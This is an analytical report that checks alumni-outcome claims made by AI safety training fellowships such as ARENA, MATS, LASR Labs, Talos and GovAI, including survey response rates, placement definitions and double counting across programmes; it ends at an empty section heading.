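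The reports have some evidence about what the course changes. Participants in ARENA 8.0 guessed that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn by themselves what the course teaches in four, excluding the project week. If they were right, the course saved them between five and six weeks. One participant said the main benefit was instead having the structure and motivation to do it at all. Without ARENA, someone like that might never have learned the material, which an estimate of time saved doesn't measure. Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them also rose, from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10.

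None of the five reports includes a follow-up on how many people from an earlier cohort who were applying for jobs found work. A few alumni reappear as speakers. Liza Tennant, who took the 5.0 course in spring 2025, returned that autumn to talk to the ARENA 6.0 cohort as a researcher at Google DeepMind. Her case shows how hard it is to credit the course, since she already knew enough about reinforcement learning to give a guest talk on it during her own cohort. After 8.0, ARENA wrote that it expected a fuller picture over the following months, as applicants heard back. For the 117 people in the four earlier cohorts, much of that information should already be on LinkedIn, and looking them up would take a few days.

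The reports also give little geographic detail. Participants in ARENA 8.0 came from the UK, the EU, the US, Canada, India and Argentina, but ARENA doesn't say how many came from each or where they went afterwards.

### Five months later: the MATS extension

MATS is a US-run programme with a London office and a ten-week main phase in Berkeley. Towards the end of that phase, fellows (formerly called scholars) can apply for an extension to finish their research, and London has been the usual place to do it. The best follow-up of people who trained at LISA covers fellows in the April to July 2024 extension, although only some of them were at LISA.

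Fifty scholars applied to that extension and 36 got in. MATS reports that 45% of them (about 16 people) signed up to work at LISA, 11% (about 4) at an office in Berkeley and 45% (about 16) remotely, but 17% of those who signed up for LISA used it little or not at all. Visas were one reason to choose London, because foreign researchers can get permission to do independent research there for up to six months, whereas the US typically limits visits to three. Visas and personal reasons also explained most of the remote work, though some scholars living in the US preferred not to move to Berkeley.

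About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some work related to it, and three (17%) had no paid work. By the bounds formula, between 31% and 81% of all 36 were working full-time on safety, and between 8% and 58% had no paid work.

Few of the people in the 61% had jobs in the usual sense. A third of respondents were doing independent research, which often depends on short grants, and 22% were doing a PhD. MATS counts 6%, or one person, as working at a technical safety organisation. Elsewhere in the same retrospective, MATS reports that about 17% found work at established organisations. That figure may include jobs outside safety, such as one scholar's technical role at a frontier lab. One person co-founded an organisation, Decode Research.

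MATS asked 16 scholars near the end of the extension what they planned to do next, so it could later compare some of those plans with what happened, which ARENA's surveys don't allow. It found four clear matches: two scholars started or continued a PhD, one founded an organisation, and one joined a safety organisation. Most scholars were aiming for a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did. In general, people rarely ended up in exactly their first or second choice.

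This is the most useful evidence for interpreting ARENA's table. The MATS scholars had been through two rounds of selection and spent more than six months on research with a mentor, and most still didn't get the job they wanted within five months. ARENA's alumni have had five weeks of teaching and a one-week project, so it would be optimistic to assume that most of those applying on the last day had a safety job by the end of the year. But MATS followed 18 people through the 2024 job market. Demand for safety researchers may well be higher now, although ARENA still described the market as highly competitive in early 2026.

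The retrospective doesn't split its results between London, Berkeley and remote scholars, and with 18 respondents the groups would be too small to compare. It reports that in the survey at the end of the extension, between 30% and 50% of respondents raised concerns about location, such as US visas, the shortage of jobs outside the Bay Area, or the lack of a research community where they lived. The survey mainly reached scholars working at LISA, so these concerns were common even among people in the largest AI safety hub outside the Bay Area.

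MATS saw the three people without work as partly its own failure. It thought they had lacked backup plans, struggled to move from a supervised programme to a job, or in some cases didn't yet have the skills and experience for one. It proposed offering more career coaching and spotting earlier which people were at risk, for instance because of visa constraints.

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

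The most widely quoted MATS figures come from its 2024 alumni survey. The survey covered the first four programmes, held between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, so respondents had finished between several months and about two years earlier. MATS received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in total.

Of the 72, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they turn out to be misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable. MATS's headline figure of 78% combines the first two groups.

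Of the alumni, 46% answered (r = 0.46), and 78% of those were working on alignment in 2024 (p = 0.78). If none of the non-respondents were, the share of all alumni working on alignment was 0.46 × 0.78, or about 36%. If all of them were, adding the 54% who didn't answer brings the share to about 90%. If non-respondents were no more likely to be in the field than respondents, the upper bound falls to 78%. Excluding independent researchers lowers p to 49% and gives a range of 23% to 77%.

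The low end of the range, 36%, would be surprising, because MATS is hard to get into and many of its alumni had already decided to work on alignment when they applied. But some answers suggest that not everyone who wanted to work in the field had found a position in it. When MATS asked what would help, 39% said job recommendations. One respondent had spent years applying for any AI safety position compatible with their circumstances, and found short-term grants too stressful. Another was a postdoc on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. A third described their current work as a project at AI Safety Camp.

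The survey covers the path into work in more detail than most. Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Respondents generally gave MATS some of the credit, and one wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Of all respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

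### One person, three or five

The 1.4% who worked on capabilities is one person out of 72. MATS first reported 7%, based on five people. It then issued a correction because two of the five hadn't finished the programme before the winter of 2023–24, so they were outside the scope of the survey. Two others had first answered in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its charts.

Adding back the two late respondents brings the figure to three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS mentions this but argues that it would be misleading, because it also left out several other alumni who answered late. Adding only the late respondents who work on capabilities would indeed inflate the share, but it would have been better to count all the late replies.

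Survey researchers sometimes treat late respondents as a clue to what non-respondents are like. Here, at least two of the late respondents worked on capabilities, compared with one of the 72 who answered in time. Those numbers are far too small to prove anything, but they are a reason not to assume that the 54% who didn't reply resemble the 46% who did. The bounds formula doesn't settle the question, because it allows the share of alumni working on capabilities to be anywhere from under 1% to 55%.

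The 1.4% figure is also not the share of alumni at frontier labs. When a reader asked about this, MATS replied that people on the labs' safety teams had generally chosen the category for alignment and control. MATS said it was separately looking up where each alumnus had ended up working, mostly from public information, which would be the right way to determine the share at frontier labs.

### A newer survey with an unclear table

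MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people replied. The results appear in *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis*, a set of 31 analyses that MATS (2026) apparently produced in May 2026 to help design its autumn selection round. The site names no author or publisher, but it draws on several years of applications and on mentors' private ratings of fellows, so it almost certainly comes from someone inside MATS or working for it. It isn't an official impact report and deserves less weight than one.

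MATS breaks down 106 of the respondents by cohort in a table. According to the table, between 83% and 100% of each cohort have a job at an AI safety organisation, which works out at about 95% overall. The text below the table gives the share as "50–80%+". The two figures may use different definitions, but without those definitions it isn't possible to tell which is more accurate.

The table also has a column for frontier labs, but it doesn't look reliable. It lists all 18 respondents from one recent cohort at a frontier lab, while also listing 94% of them at a safety organisation. The column may record something broader than current employment, or it may contain an error, so it isn't good evidence that MATS alumni go to the labs.

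According to the analysis, respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, so the results should be treated as an upper bound on what MATS achieves. The analysis gives no response rate. If MATS had 400 alumni at the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the response rate would be 31%. Even if 95% of respondents worked at safety organisations, the share among all alumni could then be as low as 29%.

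The publication column is easier to interpret. All ten respondents from the 5.0 cohort and its extension had published something since MATS, compared with 40% of those from 8.0 and 33% from the 8.1 extension. The most obvious explanation is that the later groups had only just finished. A programme that surveys its alumni soon after they leave will therefore look less successful than one that waits, even if the two are equally good.

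MATS has a better source for publications than the survey. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker that records each fellow's papers and citations, whether or not they answer emails. The tracker has 584 entries for cohorts 5.0 to 9.0.

### Where LASR Labs' 90% comes from

LASR Labs makes the strongest claim of the three programmes, that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Participants spend 13 weeks in London writing a research paper in teams of three or four. The round that begins in January 2027 pays £15,000, up from £11,000 in earlier rounds.

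The percentage is fairly recent. In an October 2024 email to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs* named some places where alumni had gone, including OpenAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but gave no percentage. The call for applications that closed in April 2025 had a similar list, also without a percentage. In that call, LASR Labs added that "many more" alumni had continued working with their supervisors or were doing safety research in a PhD.

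LASR Labs had added the 90% figure by its next call, which closed in October 2025. It put the figure before the list of employers but didn't change the next sentence, so it was now claiming that 90% of alumni worked in the field and "many more" were with supervisors or in PhDs. Read literally, that can't be right, since only 10% of alumni were left. In the call that closed in March 2026, LASR Labs changed "many more" to "many".

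This small edit affects what the 90% includes. LASR Labs had five teams in 2023 and produced five papers in 2024. At three or four people a team, that makes 30 to 40 alumni, plus those from the spring of 2025. A tenth of them would be only a handful, hardly enough for "many" to be in PhDs or still with their supervisors. So the 90% almost certainly includes those two groups. They may well be doing good safety research, but a reader who sees the figure next to names like Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute could easily think that 90% got a job.

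LASR Labs repeated the figure in the call that closed in September 2026, although it had added Geodesic Research and the EU's AI Act office to the list of employers. Two more cohorts had finished since the figure first appeared, one in October 2025 and one in April 2026. They may have done as well as the earlier ones, or LASR Labs may not have recalculated the figure. In a message to the same mailing list in March 2026, Nawab (2026) wrote that 90% of alumni "go on to work in AI safety". This wording omits "security" and makes a count of past cohorts sound like a general rule.

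None of these calls gives the number of alumni, the date of the count or the method. Suppose LASR Labs had 60 alumni, traced 50 of them and counted 45 in the field. It could truthfully report that 90% of the alumni it traced were in the field, though the share of all 60 could be anywhere from 75% to 92%. If 15 of the 45 were PhD students or still finishing papers with their supervisors, only half of all the alumni would be known to have a job in the field. A programme of this size could give the real numbers in one sentence of its next call for applications.

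The claim could still be true, and there are good reasons to expect a high figure. Joe Hardie, co-director of Arcadia Impact, which runs LASR Labs, told Gaspar that one round attracted about 500 applications. Candidates go through a written application, a coding test and an interview. Hardie said that participants typically understand AI safety well and are already fairly motivated by it, partly because LASR Labs advertises among people who think about these issues. Many have taken an introductory course such as BlueDot's. If a programme picks the most capable few per cent of such a group, most of them will probably be working in the field a year later, and some would have been there even without the 13 weeks in London.

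## The Talos Fellowship: training for EU AI policy jobs

The Talos Fellowship trains people for policy jobs rather than research. In a November 2025 fundraising appeal, Talos Network reported that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) had moved into roles contributing directly to AI policy and safety. Unlike LASR Labs, it published the count behind its percentage, but it didn't explain which roles qualified or when it had checked.

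Training for Good, a small training organisation, founded the programme in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. The organisation later split into Talos and Tarbell, which trains journalists.

### From a reading group to a paid placement

Fellows start with eight weeks of part-time online study, which includes readings, discussions and guest speakers. They then spend a week in Brussels meeting people who work on AI policy. *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (Mason-Williams, 2025) describes workshops on how EU laws are made and how to pitch a policy, and talks by staff from the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on advanced models. Mason-Williams did all this alongside a PhD, so fellows don't have to give up their existing work or studies.

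Some fellows then take a paid placement of four to six months, usually at a think tank. Talos pays for it, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that hosted three fellows in autumn 2025, confirms this in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. Talos estimates that a six-month placement costs €20,000.

A host can therefore try out a junior researcher for half a year without paying a salary. The fellow gets policy experience, contacts and often a publication, and may be offered a job at the end or apply elsewhere with a much better CV. Fellows who don't take a placement have to find a policy job themselves. In the early editions, they got a month of help with applications to the European Commission, political parties and similar employers. Training for Good's *Apply now for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023* promised that fellows would leave with either experience,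 such as a five-month internship, or completed applications to EU institutions.

### Which 83 people?

Talos has published several alumni totals that don't obviously fit together. Conrad reported 66 graduates in an earlier appeal, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*. The November 2025 appeal gives 83 alumni in the placement figure but "over 100 professionals" in the alumni network.

Talos most likely counted everyone who had finished by the summer of 2025 and left out the cohort that trained that autumn. Conrad expected the next two cohorts to have 35 to 40 fellows in total, which would bring the number of graduates from 66 to just over 100. One cohort would bring it close to 83, since Mason-Williams's cohort in spring 2025 had 20 people.

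Leaving them out would be reasonable, as they had hardly had time to find a job. But if the 83 are the alumni Talos managed to trace, the share of all 100 alumni in relevant roles could be anywhere from 58%, if none of the other 17 had one, to 75%, if all of them did. Even 58% would be a good result for a programme with at most three weeks' worth of full-time training.

In a 2026 advert for someone to run a new programme, Talos Network reported 130 alumni and wrote that "over 70%" of fellows had moved into roles that directly shape AI safety policy. If that percentage covers all 130, at least 92 people have moved into such roles, 34 more than in the previous count, although the number of alumni had grown by only 47. Recent fellows may have found jobs quickly and some earlier ones may have moved into the field late, or Talos may have repeated the old percentage beside the new total. The new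 wording is also stronger, because many jobs contribute to AI policy without directly shaping it.

### Does a placement count as a role?

Talos doesn't say whether it counts the placements it pays for, and this could change the result a lot. If 10 of the 58 were on one of these placements at the time, only 48 of the 83 alumni (58%) had found a role that someone else was paying for. Talos Network has advertised the fellowship on a Brussels jobs site as an internship or traineeship, and few people would consider an internship a completed career change.

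The spring 2025 cohort trained from about January to April, so a six-month placement would have ended around October. If Talos counted just before its November appeal, few of the 83 would still have been on placements. If it counted in the summer, a good part of that cohort might have been. The phrase "have transitioned" is also a problem, because it could cover someone who spent six months at a think tank in 2023 and now works in consulting.

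Talos has never published how many placements turn into jobs. Conrad wrote only that "many" become full-time roles. In the later appeal, Talos claimed that placements significantly increase a fellow's chances of getting a high-impact job. It also said that many hosts have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022 and see Talos as their best way to recruit. Those hosts are presumably happy with the fellows, though it is easier to be satisfied when the fellows cost them nothing.

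Testing the claim about improved chances requires comparing fellows who did a placement with those who didn't. Even that comparison would be misleading, because Talos offers placements to its "top fellows", who would probably have done better on the job market anyway. A more useful table would show how many people started a placement, how many the host then hired, how many found another policy job within a year, and how many did neither.

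There is no published information about the other 25 alumni as a group, but a few individual cases suggest what some might be doing. In November 2022, Training for Good reported that two of its first 12 fellows were using what they had learned for other goals, such as linking policy and research during a PhD at Stanford. Mason-Williams remained a PhD student after the fellowship. He wrote a paper on why AI policy needs more reproducible research, presented it at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, and now helps to organise Talos events in London. Talos could reasonably put him in either group. Other alumni may be looking for work, doing another fellowship, or still working in another area of policy.

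The Centre for Future Generations links to what it describes as the full alumni network, so an outsider could probably settle much of this, including who is still in Brussels, by tracking alumni profiles.

### European policy outside Brussels

Talos names some of the places where alumni work and, separately, 13 organisations that host placements. The two groups are easy to confuse because several think tanks are in both.

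| Type of organisation | Where alumni have found roles | Where fellows do placements |
|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | European Commission, including the EU AI Office | None named |
| Brussels think tanks | Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), Centre for Future Generations | CEPS, Centre for Future Generations, European Policy Centre |
| US-founded nonprofits that also work on EU policy | The Future Society | The Future Society, Future of Life Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, Open Markets Institute |
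| National parliaments, and think tanks in other European countries | Unnamed parliaments, SaferAI (France) | SaferAI, Interface (Germany), Pour Demain (Switzerland) |
| International organisations and groups working with them | OECD (Paris) | OECD.AI (Paris), Simon Institute (Geneva) |
| UK bodies | UK AI Security Institute, RAND Europe, Apollo Research | Ada Lovelace Institute |

Six of the 13 hosts have their main office in Paris, Berlin, London or Switzerland. RAND Europe has its headquarters in Cambridge but also works from Brussels, so knowing someone's employer isn't enough to tell where they live. A Talos fellow who joins the UK AI Security Institute has entered AI policy but does not enforce EU law.

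Only one host, OECD.AI, is part of a public body. In the appeal, Talos nonetheless told donors that €20,000 would pay for a placement "in a European institution", then listed mostly think tanks. Elsewhere in the appeal, it explained why it had so few public hosts. Most of its money had come from one American funder, Coefficient Giving, and public bodies can be reluctant or unable to accept staff funded by a single foreign donor. Talos therefore wanted €200,000 from other donors. It has since found at least one, but that donor is also a US nonprofit and hosts placements itself. Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records the grant as $129,000.

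Alumni at the Commission had to apply through the usual routes, perhaps after a placement at a think tank, and probably weren't hired because they had impressed a host during a placement. Their jobs are therefore better evidence that employers other than placement hosts value Talos fellows, but they don't show how much the fellowship helped. The 2023 edition took only EU citizens, partly because many jobs in the institutions require EU citizenship, and Talos still strongly prefers EU citizens. Most alumni in Brussels are therefore likely to be Europeans who stayed in Europe, though not necessarily in their home country.

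A few alumni have founded organisations. Talos names the Arq Foundation, the KIRA Center in Germany and CeSIA in France. The fellowship now has a trial track for people with ideas for new policy organisations, and Talos plans a separate programme for them in February 2027.

### What employers think

Talos told donors that a survey by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, had "independently validated" its success by ranking it the second-best source of AI policy talent in the world. The survey supports a weaker claim. 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run AI safety organisations about hiring, and *Survey results* (2025) ranks the best steps for learning the skills to get a job. BlueDot's courses came first and the Talos Fellowship second, followed by MATS, GovAI's fellowships, ERA and Pivotal.

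The 80,000 Hours responses don't rank programmes by how many policy staff come from them. MATS mostly trains technical researchers, and BlueDot's courses last a few days. 80,000 Hours also reports only that several programmes came up more than once, not how many people mentioned each, so Talos could have had just one more mention than MATS among the 38 respondents.

Still, the survey is better evidence that employers value the fellowship than Talos's own 70% placement rate. That rate could be high because Talos picked very employable people, even if employers thought the fellowship was useless. An employer who recommends the fellowship to job hunters presumably thinks that it teaches something, or at least that having done it is a good sign. The result is quite an achievement for Talos, which had fewer than 100 alumni at the time, while BlueDot had thousands. The main caution is that 80,000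 Hours didn't name the respondents, so some may run organisations that get free staff from Talos.

The same employers said they had trouble finding people with policy experience, and also European citizens who understand AI. They thought one to three years of general policy experience was enough to be useful. Talos supplies both kinds of candidate, and its placements provide the policy experience. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and similarly recommended that training programmes place people directly in policy organisations.

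### The person who would have got the job otherwise

A commenter on the fundraising appeal asked whether Talos fellows do more to reduce AI risk than whoever would have been hired instead. Talos had listed several uncertainties about its work but not this one.

How much difference Talos makes probably depends on whether a fellow takes a placement or an ordinary job. If a think tank has no budget for another researcher and Talos pays for one, the fellow hasn't displaced anyone. A vacancy at the EU AI Office, however, would otherwise have gone to someone else. If European citizens who understand AI are as scarce as employers say, that person might have known much less about the subject. For a vacancy at a small safety think tank, where nearly every applicant cares about AI risk, the difference between the fellow and the runner-up could be close to nothing. The jobs that look best on a list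 of alumni successes are therefore not always the ones where Talos made the most difference.

Talos could at least find out whether fellows would have entered the field without it, by comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed out. Mason-Williams writes that his cohort of 20 was chosen from thousands of applicants, so there must have been some. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, is making this kind of comparison for four American public-sector fellowships. It uses professional profiles to follow fellows and rejected finalists for up to nine years after the programme, to see who stays in government.

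### The evaluation that never appeared

Training for Good originally planned to measure more than a placement rate. In its November 2022 update, it described the number of career changes as a "proxy" for how much more good a fellow would do over a lifetime than they would have done without the fellowship, adjusted for how much of the difference was due to the programme. Training for Good planned an external review for the second half of 2023 and intended to publish it by default.

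Training for Good kept promising the review for about a year. *Training for Good*, a page by Charity Entrepreneurship, the incubator that helped start the organisation, scheduled the review for October 2023. Later that year, Training for Good wrote in *Hiring a CEO and EU Tech Policy Lead* that it expected to publish the results in early 2024, and that it was doubling the size of the programme because the first signs were very good. Neither Training for Good nor Talos appears to have published the evaluation. When Talos was preparing to expand in 2026, it advertised for a consultant to spend about three months evaluating its impact to date and setting up a monitoring system, which suggests that it didn't have a good one.

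The outcome figures that Training for Good did publish are small and sometimes inconsistent. It reported in one part of its 2022 update that six of the first 12 fellows were on placements, and in another that it had placed seven. By August 2023 the total placed had reached 13. Training for Good warned then that a successful career change can take 18 months or more to show, though a year earlier it had hoped to see clear signs within six months.

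In 2023, Training for Good expected to move four to eight people into full-time AI governance jobs in Europe. It had supported about 30 fellows by the end of that year, so the second cohort had roughly 18 people. Even if all the new jobs went to that cohort, only 22% to 44% of its members would have got one, compared with the 70% Talos later reported. Perhaps the fellowship did much better than its founders expected, helped by the jobs that the EU's AI Act created. But much of the gap could come from different definitions, since the forecast covered a single year and only full-time jobs in Europe, while Talos's figure gave some alumni three years and may include placements.

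### Mid-career professionals

In 2026 Talos added the Policy Leaders Programme for people who already have a career. Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026) lists the terms. Participants study online for about ten hours a week over six weeks and attend a week-long summit in Brussels. Those with at least eight years' experience can apply for a 12-month placement in Brussels that pays €5,000 a month. The pay alone comes to €60,000, more than the €50,000 Talos had told donors a senior placement would cost.

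Talos believes that organisations in Brussels badly need senior staff and that experienced people could have an impact sooner, but it told donors this was untested. It has since called the first pilot strong but has not published any results.

The programme will also make Talos's placement rate harder to interpret, because a second track is for people with at least 12 years' experience who want to bring AI safety into their current job. A senior official who returns to her ministry afterwards hasn't moved into a new role, even if she spends the next five years working on AI. Talos will have to count her as a failure, leave her out of the rate, or widen its definition of success to include people who never changed jobs.

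## Fellows who go on to another fellowship

Programmes rarely say how many of their alumni go on to another fellowship, so the best estimate comes from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, for which he collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had done one of nine fellowships or were doing one at the time.

Four of the nine are European programmes: ERA in Cambridge, Pivotal in London, Talos in Brussels, and GovAI, which moved from Oxford to London in April 2025. They account for about half the profiles. Most of the rest come from MATS, which is American despite its London office. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is an American think tank, and Apart works remotely. Tarbell, a journalism programme that shares its origins with Talos, places fellows in newsrooms, including American ones. PIBBSS pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary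 biology with AI safety mentors. Its 2026 fellowship was in London, according to *Three opportunities from Principles of Intelligence*, but Clay collected his data before then.

Clay built the dataset in the summer of 2025. GreaterWrong, which mirrors the forum where he posted the results, dates the post to 2 January 2026. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) mistakenly dates it to January 2024 and remarks that nobody seems to have taken up its question about the counterfactual since, but people had had only months to do so.

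### How many do a second one

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) did at least one other fellowship. Eighty did one before the fellowship that put them in the dataset and 72 did one afterwards, so 13 are in both groups.

| Programme | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
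| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

Across the four European programmes, 51 of 331 fellows (15%) did another fellowship afterwards, about twice the share at MATS. ERA has the highest rate, and its fellows were twice as likely to do another fellowship after ERA as before it. Clay calls ERA a "feeder" and finds this surprising, because the programme is about as prestigious and competitive as most of the others. One person who had applied to several of the programmes was less surprised, and commented that MATS and GovAI seemed to expect more background than ERA, Pivotal or Talos.

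The differences between the European programmes are small in absolute terms. Four more repeat fellows would have put Pivotal level with ERA. The gap between ERA and MATS is harder to attribute to chance, but some of it may come from how the programmes divide up their time. MATS lets many fellows stay on for several more months. Pivotal offers up to six months of extra funding and workspace, and says it accepted about 90% of extension applications in a recent cohort. Someone who stays on at either programme has done one fellowship, while an ERA fellow who spends the same extra months at GovAI has done two, although both may have had nearly the same amount of training.

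The true rates are probably higher than those in the table. The dataset includes people who were still in a fellowship or had just finished one, so they had had little or no time to do another. Clay also thinks people are less likely to put junior programmes on LinkedIn, so the figures for earlier fellowships probably miss some reading groups, bootcamps and part-time projects.

### Which programmes share people

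Clay also counted how often people had moved directly between two programmes, in either direction. On the technical side, the most common moves were between MATS and SPAR, a part-time remote research programme (13 moves), MATS and AI Safety Camp (9), and MATS and ARENA (7). In governance, they were between GovAI and ERA (13), GovAI and IAPS (9), and GovAI and Talos (7). There were six moves between MATS and ERA, and four each between GovAI and Pivotal and between MATS and Talos.

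It is therefore common for people to combine a European programme with MATS or GovAI. But the links don't show which programme came first or where anyone settled. The seven links between GovAI and Talos, for example, could be people who trained in Brussels and then went to GovAI, or the reverse.

The exact numbers are also doubtful. Clay reports nine links between GovAI and IAPS, yet only four of the 12 IAPS fellows in his main table had done any other fellowship. Similarly, he reports a total of 33 links between GovAI and ERA, IAPS, Talos and Pivotal, but the main table shows only 27 moves before or after GovAI. He may have counted some moves twice, once from each programme's list. The ranking may well still hold, since the same mistake would affect most pairs, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the difference between nine links and seven.

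### Is it a waste?

Clay thinks it is inefficient that more than one in ten people do another fellowship. He chose these nine because he believed that each could lead directly to a job, and none is designed to be much more senior than most of the others. If somebody needs a second fellowship, the first may not have prepared them for a job. Places are also scarce, and one that goes to someone who has already had three months of training can't go to a newcomer. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports about 18,000 applications in 2025 for 81 places, or more than 200 for each.

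Several people who replied to him disagreed. One described a fellowship as funding and mentorship for changing careers, and thought it natural that some people need three months and others six. Another had found that on average about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared them to students who do several internships before they graduate. Those students are usually working out what they like and collecting references, and people don't generally take a second internship as a sign that the first one failed.

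The second view seems more plausible for most of these people. Six months is a short time to enter a new field, and moving from ERA to GovAI might give someone a better mentor or a topic closer to the job they want. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the organisation's first comprehensive alumni survey, in which the average respondent estimated that three months at GovAI had brought their career forward by a year. That is only the fellows' own guess, but if it is even half right, a second fellowship could easily be worth the time.

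Clay's worry is more persuasive for people who take another fellowship because they have nowhere else to go. One commenter wondered how many come back mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant to continue their own research. The dataset doesn't distinguish these fellows from those who are moving up. That would require knowing whether they looked for jobs between fellowships and what they did after the second one. Six months of training would look like a reasonable investment if most of them had a job a year later, but more like waiting for a job if many were on a third fellowship.

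### Counting the same people twice

Adding up programmes' alumni totals counts people who did more than one fellowship more than once. Hamish Low, for example, was a summer fellow at GovAI before he became one of IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows*. One person listed in ERA's *Our Fellows* had already done ARENA and other programmes, and had also taught for BlueDot.

The nine rows in Clay's table add up to 665, 18 more than his total of 647, presumably because some people appear under two programmes. That would make the overlap among the nine about 3%. The overlap seems larger based on the links between programmes, since his list of the strongest links alone includes 43 between pairs of the nine, though that number may be too high for the reason above.

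The overlap is much larger when programmes outside the nine, such as SPAR, ARENA and AI Safety Camp, are included. Each of the 139 people who did another fellowship could be counted in at least two alumni totals, so the totals for 647 people would add up to at least 786, which is 21% too high.

Double counting matters more as the number of fellowships grows. Thomas-Walters quotes an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. If 12.4% of them have done a fellowship before, as in Clay's data, roughly 250 to 310 will already be in another programme's alumni total. Thomas-Walters writes that Kairos, which runs training programmes, is building Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and applicants. If enough programmes joined, it could give each person a single entry.

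### Who is still in the field

Clay estimated more roughly that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He doesn't say whether universities count as non-profits, so the estimate doesn't show how many were in academia. When a commenter asked how he defined working in AI safety, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

He also doesn't say how he classified people who were on a second fellowship. If he counted them as working in the field, some of the 80% were still in training. This could make a noticeable difference, because up to 72 people had gone on to another programme, though many of them had presumably finished it by then.

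The missing profiles matter even more. Clay guesses that he found between a third and a half of all alumni. If he found half, the share of all alumni still in AI safety could be from 40% to 90%, and if he found a third, from 27% to 93%. People who left are probably under-represented, so the true share is likely below 80%. A commenter mentioned that some senior people delete the fellowship from their profile to get fewer messages from strangers, which would raise the true share. The commenter thought they were less common than people who had left, which seems right.

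Coverage also differs between programmes. Clay found 218 people from MATS, which has claimed 446 alumni, and 67 from Pivotal, which later reported 129. ERA says it has supported more than 200 fellows, so the 84 he found are at most 42% of them. He found 62 people from Talos, about 75% of the 83 alumni it reported in late 2025, though some of the 62 may still have been in the programme. Missing people are therefore least likely to badly distort his figures for Talos. He didn't publish the share of each programme's alumni still in the field, which would have been a useful check on the 70% that Talos claims.

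Another commenter asked about frontier labs. Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at one, excluding those explicitly on a lab's safety team. The total share at the labs must be higher, but he didn't give it. The 4.5% also doesn't show how many people work on making models more capable, because the labs employ lawyers, policy staff and engineers who do other things.

### What ERA, Pivotal and GovAI publish

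ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of ERA's 200 or more fellows (at most 14%) and their employers. ERA chose them because they are working on risks from frontier AI, so the list excludes anyone who left the field. Some of the other fellows may never have meant to work on AI. In 2023, ERA described its programme as a summer fellowship for junior researchers interested in existential risk, which includes threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. It also mentioned an in-house evaluation that it might publish later, but the alumni page has only names and testimonials.

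Nine of the 27 are at organisations with their main office in London: four at GovAI, three at UK AISI, and one each at Apollo Research and Conjecture. Many of the rest are at American organisations. Harvard is the only university, and none of the 27 is at a frontier lab. ERA doesn't list cities or say where people came from.

The list is also out of date in places. ERA lists Claire Dennis at GovAI, but according to a profile of her on the same page, she now works at Microsoft. At GovAI she was a Research Scholar, which is a one-year visiting research post, and a list of employers doesn't distinguish that from a permanent job.

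Pivotal doesn't say how many alumni went to each destination, but it is the only one of the three to name European universities where alumni have started PhDs. Its call for applicants lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places where people have gone on to work, and an event page, *Inside Pivotal*, similarly lists MATS alongside GovAI and UK AISI. Pivotal thus presents a second fellowship as a success, while Clay sees it as a possible sign of inefficiency.

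GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni had settled into a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The remaining 40% were mostly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. A fellow who moved to Pivotal or MATS would presumably not count towards the 60%. The fixed date and the exclusion of temporary roles make this a better measure than most programmes use, but they also lower the figure, so it can't be compared directly with the 90% for LASR Labs.

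The report doesn't include the number of people behind the 60% or how GovAI traced them. It also doesn't show how many alumni are in European academia, because it doesn't separate PhD students from the rest of the 40%. GovAI has now built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, so it could probably publish this information. It would need to break down its cohorts by location, since it ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and planned a larger one there for summer 2026.

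The simplest approach for a small programme is to list what each fellow did, as IAPS does for its 12 fellows from 2024. One became a senior programme manager at Microsoft, and another, a former software engineer, accepted a position at GovAI in London.

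## Student groups and introductory courses

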